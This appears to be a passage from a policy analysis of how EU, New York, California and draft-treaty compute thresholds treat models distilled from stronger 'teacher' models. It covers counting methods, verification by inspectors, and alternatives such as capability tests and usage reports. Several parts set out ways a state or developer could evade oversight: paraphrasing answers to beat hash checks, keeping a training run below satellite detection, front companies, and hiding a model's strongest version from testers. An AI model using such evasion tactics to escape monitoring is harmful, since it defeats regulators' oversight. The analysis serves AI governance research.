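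The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", whose developers must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP of compute in total. Under a recital in the Act, this total includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material that an AI model writes.

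Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should count the computation used to generate any synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including examples they discard. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps ten must count the computation for all 100. The guidelines have no exception for samples from another company's model, so the student model's developer should apparently count the computation behind answers it bought. But the Commission doesn't directly discuss bought or stolen answers. The guidelines aren't binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

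By the earlier calculation for a teacher of this size, generating the answers took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. This brings the student's total to 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold of 10^25. To reach the threshold this way, the developer would have to buy about 15 trillion tokens, as much text as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

The student's developer couldn't do this calculation accurately, because American companies don't publish the size of their leading models. Generating the answers would have taken 8 × 10^22 FLOP if the teacher had 50 billion active parameters, and 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP if it had a trillion. The teacher may also have produced hidden reasoning that the developer never saw. This uncertainty would rarely matter, because the Commission accepts an estimate that the developer honestly believes is accurate to within 30%, and 30% of the student's total is about four times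 what the answers add.

The Commission lets developers leave out the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation. If the teacher's training counted, the student's total would be 2.04 × 10^26 FLOP, twenty times the threshold. Developers may also omit exploratory research that helps only through the lessons people draw from it, and a distiller may be able to skip that research. So even an accurate EU total would show little of what the student gained from its teacher.

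The guidelines have two further gaps. Developers needn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because they often can't distinguish it from other public text. A developer that downloads a published set of Claude's answers therefore doesn't count the compute that produced them. The guidelines are also unclear about whether developers must count the compute a teacher uses to grade the student's attempts. They exempt the compute used to train a reward model, which does this kind of grading, but their general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and that could include running the grader.

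A company that distills its own model may face a stricter rule than a rival that distills it. The Commission treats a provider's development work after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation as one reason for defining a model so broadly. A small model that Anthropic distilled from a regulated Claude model might therefore remain regulated, while a rival's student model with the same abilities would be counted separately. The outcome is less clear if Anthropic pre-trains the small model separately.

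The Act can also place a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP in its upper tier. A model belongs there if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria for designation, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces, include training compute, the number of parameters, and the quality or size of the dataset. A large set of a stronger model's answers could plausibly count as high-quality data.

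This is the EU's best tool against a distilled model, but the Commission would have to notice the model first. Until the Commission adopts a further legal act on benchmarks, a developer has to notify it only if the model passes a compute threshold or is a modified version of a model that already has high-impact capabilities, and the student meets neither condition. The standard for high-impact capabilities also rises as the leading models improve, so a student that stays several months behind might never match the most advanced models, even after its abilities have become dangerous.

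### New York's distillation clause

New York lawmakers tried to cover distilled models directly. The first draft of the state's RAISE Act, available on the New York State Senate's website, defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million or any model that a developer distilled from one. The version that passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered a distilled model only if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

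The hypothetical student would just have qualified as a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that V3's pre-training cost $5.3 million for 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the student's 4 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $6.4 million at the same speed and price. But the Act placed duties only on a "large developer", one that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. The student's developer would have had to train sixteen such students to pass that threshold. Failed experiments and payments for the teacher's answers would not have counted toward it, because the Act considered only the compute cost of final training runs.

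The definition of distillation would also have been hard to apply. It covered supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. A developer can't easily tell whether a rival's model is larger than its own. Reinforcement learning with the teacher as a grader might not count as supervised learning. The teacher also had to be a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a second company could have distilled the student without being covered. CNAS expects capabilities to spread between Chinese developers through this kind of second-hand distillation.

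The definition did not require intent either. A developer that had collected OpenAI's answers from the web, as DeepSeek did for V3, might have had to argue in court that it had not distilled anything.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment removed both the distillation clause and the minimum cost, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new text defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model (New York State Senate, 2026). A distiller doesn't change the teacher model, so the teacher's training doesn't count toward the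 student's total.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies that only use other developers' models, including through an API, are not frontier developers. The student's developer trains its own model, so this exclusion does not cover it. It falls outside the law because it used only 4% of the threshold.

The amendment also removed two duties that could have made the owners of teacher models pay attention to distillation. The 2025 text required a large developer to report unauthorized use of its frontier model within 72 hours if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm, which might have covered some distillation campaigns. It also required the developer to describe how it tested whether someone could use its model to create another frontier model in a way that raised this risk. The amended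 list of reportable incidents includes some cases of unauthorized access to a model's weights, but not the collection of its answers.

### California and the adjustable threshold

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses the same limit of 10^26 operations and nearly the same wording about fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) does not mention synthetic data or distillation. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same number for a federal reporting rule, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

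The table shows how each rule treats the hypothetical student.

| Rule | Amount that counts | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | Covered |
| EU, systemic risk | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Not presumed; the Commission could designate it |
| New York, first draft | Distilled from a frontier model | No minimum for the student | Frontier model, but its developer is too small to have duties |
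| New York, passed in June 2025 | $6.4 million | $5 million | Frontier model, but its developer is too small to have duties |
| New York, as amended | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Not covered |
| California | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Not covered |

A regulator could account for distillation by lowering the compute threshold for everyone. If distillation made a student perform like a model trained with three times its compute, the EU could divide its threshold by three. The student would then exceed the new limit of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission has the power to adjust the threshold for technological advances such as better algorithms. It would not have to prove that anyone had distilled a particular model, but the lower threshold would also cover developers that had not used a teacher model. The student would still be far below the American thresholds if they were divided by three.

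California must reconsider its definitions every year, and the state's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, how simple a definition is to apply and whether outsiders can verify it. A distillation clause would be hard for outsiders to verify because most of the evidence is in private records. The legislature recognized that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

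### Treaty limits on training compute

A law can require a company to keep records and fine it for lying, but rival governments can't rely on each other's records in the same way, so proposals for international limits include inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Inspectors would have physical access to chips, at least initially.

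These limits are so low that the hypothetical student would be illegal even without a teacher. Distillation matters more for what a developer can do below the limits, especially if the developer starts from an existing model. The table applies the two thresholds to training runs described earlier, counting only the new computation.

| Training run | FLOP | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|
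| Shanghai Jiao Tong University's 10,750 examples, on Qwen2.5-72B | 2.3 × 10^19 | Below the monitoring threshold |
| R1's 800,000 examples, on V3 | 2.8 × 10^21 | Below the monitoring threshold |
| Answers from 151 million exchanges, on a model of V3's size | 1.7 × 10^23 | Monitored |
| The hypothetical student, from the beginning | 4 × 10^24 | Prohibited |

Fine-tuning V3 on a dataset as large as R1's would thus fall below even the monitoring threshold. A treaty could prevent this by adding the original model's training to the total, as the EU does when a developer reuses another model's weights. That would work if the original were a known open-weight model, but the total would still leave out the teacher's training.

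Inspectors would first determine whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Distillation involves both, possibly in different countries, and each would look like ordinary work to an inspector.

A government that refused inspections could also hide a run of this size fairly easily. Training the hypothetical student in ninety days would take 640 to 1,500 chips at the two chip speeds used earlier, and would draw at most about 2 MW. This is well below the 10 MW that Koopmanschap and Barten give as the lower limit for reliable detection by satellite.

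The MIRI draft would restrict AI research as well as chips, because better algorithms let developers do more with less compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how an international technical body might enforce research restrictions, but leaves open which research to prohibit. The ban could cover work on new distillation methods if it helped developers build more capable models below the compute limit. Collecting a rival model's answers and training on them with a published method requires little research, so the treaty would probably have to prohibit that separately.

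Inspectors might learn about distillation through interviews and whistleblowers, which the MIRI draft includes among its means of verification. An engineer who prepared the training data would know which model wrote it. But interviewing that engineer privately requires the government's permission, and a whistleblower in a closed state would take an enormous risk.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that would receive reports of computation directly from monitored hardware. The agency could lower the legal limit to compensate for better algorithms and for distillation. If learning from a teacher model cut the training compute needed by a factor of three, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would become 3.3 × 10^23. However, the right factor probably differs between skills, and if an ability took only a few thousand examples to transfer, no workable limit on training compute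 would prevent the transfer.

### Adding the teacher's compute

A more ambitious treaty might try to count the teacher's computation in full. The student's total would then be

C + 2 × N × G + f × T

where C is the compute used on the student developer's chips. N is the teacher's number of active parameters, G is the number of tokens it processed for the developer, and T is the compute used to train the teacher. The fraction f is the share of the teacher's training that the treaty assigns to the student.

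Inspectors at the student's data center could measure only C. The teacher's provider knows N and T but may not know G, because the requests may have come through resellers under hundreds of names. The student's developer knows what text it received, but if it bought saved conversations, it may not know which model generated them. To calculate the total, inspectors would need both companies' records and some way to match them.

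Even complete records would not determine f, the share of a teacher's training compute that counts toward its student. If f is 1, all of the teacher's compute counts, however little of its text the student trained on. The 1,000 examples used to train s1 would have added all of Gemini's training compute to a run that took 26 minutes. Because the web is full of chatbot answers, almost every new model would exceed the limit.

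Counting a proportional share of the teacher's compute has the opposite problem, because it can add very little to the student's total however much the student learned. Suppose a teacher processes 10^15 tokens for all its customers over its lifetime, and the student's developer receives 7.6 × 10^11 of them. The student's share of the teacher's 2 × 10^26 FLOP would be 0.076%, or about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which adds only 4% to the student's own compute.

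An overestimate based on a competitor's private logs could put a model above the legal limit, so the accused state would have good reason to demand an independent check. Inspectors might compare hashes of the provider's answers with hashes of the student's training data, which would reveal less about the provider and its customers than opening the logs. They would still need access to the training data, and the student's developer could defeat a simple comparison by paraphrasing the answers.

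### Alternatives to counting compute

Governments could instead test what a model can do, or monitor and restrict the teacher.

| Method | What it needs from a hostile state | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Nothing for a model that outsiders can use; access to any other model | Secret models, and abilities that the developer hides |
| Usage reports from providers | Nothing | Resold conversations, open-weight teachers, accounts that nobody links |
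| Customer identity checks | Nothing | Front companies and borrowed identities |
| Limits on releasing strong teachers | Nothing for teachers abroad | Answers already collected, and teachers in countries without limits |

Capability tests address the main weakness of compute thresholds, because the result doesn't depend on whether a model's ability came from chips, algorithms or a teacher. CAISI has tested DeepSeek's open-weight models on its own servers, so testing a released model doesn't require the developer's help. A hostile state can avoid the test by keeping the model secret or releasing a weaker version. If the state agreed to admit inspectors, they could test the model inside its data center, but they would have to make sure it was the strongest one there. Tests also happen only after at least some of the training, so they are less effective than a cap on chips at preventing a developer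 from crossing a limit.

A government could require its AI companies to file usage reports on large, coordinated collections of their models' answers, with totals by model and type of task. Combining the reports would show whether a distiller blocked by one company had moved to another. The reports would give investigators a rough idea of how much material a foreign developer might have, but not whether the developer trained on it. There would be no usage report if the distiller ran an open-weight teacher on its own hardware.

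Identity checks make these reports more useful because they give investigators a name to connect with the traffic. The checks work less well against a government than against an ordinary company. A state can set up businesses abroad and pay real people to open accounts, and its intelligence service has more practice at this than an AI lab does. Wei and Shu observe that access control makes extraction harder, but that even a closely monitored API may leak enough for partial imitation, which fits Anthropic's experience with replacement accounts.

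A provider can sell a weaker model to the public and let only a small group use its strongest one, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Outsiders then cannot distill the strongest model unless someone in that group passes on its answers. This restriction needs no agreement from a hostile state and works equally well whether the student model is secret or public.

Withholding the stronger model is also the most burdensome option, because every ordinary customer loses access to it and the provider loses revenue that would help pay for the next one. If only one company holds back, distillers can use a competitor's model of similar strength. Governments would therefore have to coordinate the limits among all the countries that have such models. Open-weight releases would need the strictest limits because nobody can withdraw them.

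Limits on teacher models would also make chip counts more informative. A state that can't get answers from a stronger foreign model has to develop more of the capability on its own chips, where compute-based monitoring is more likely to detect the work. The limits stop helping once the state has a strong teacher of its own, because it can then train many students with less compute and without querying foreign models.
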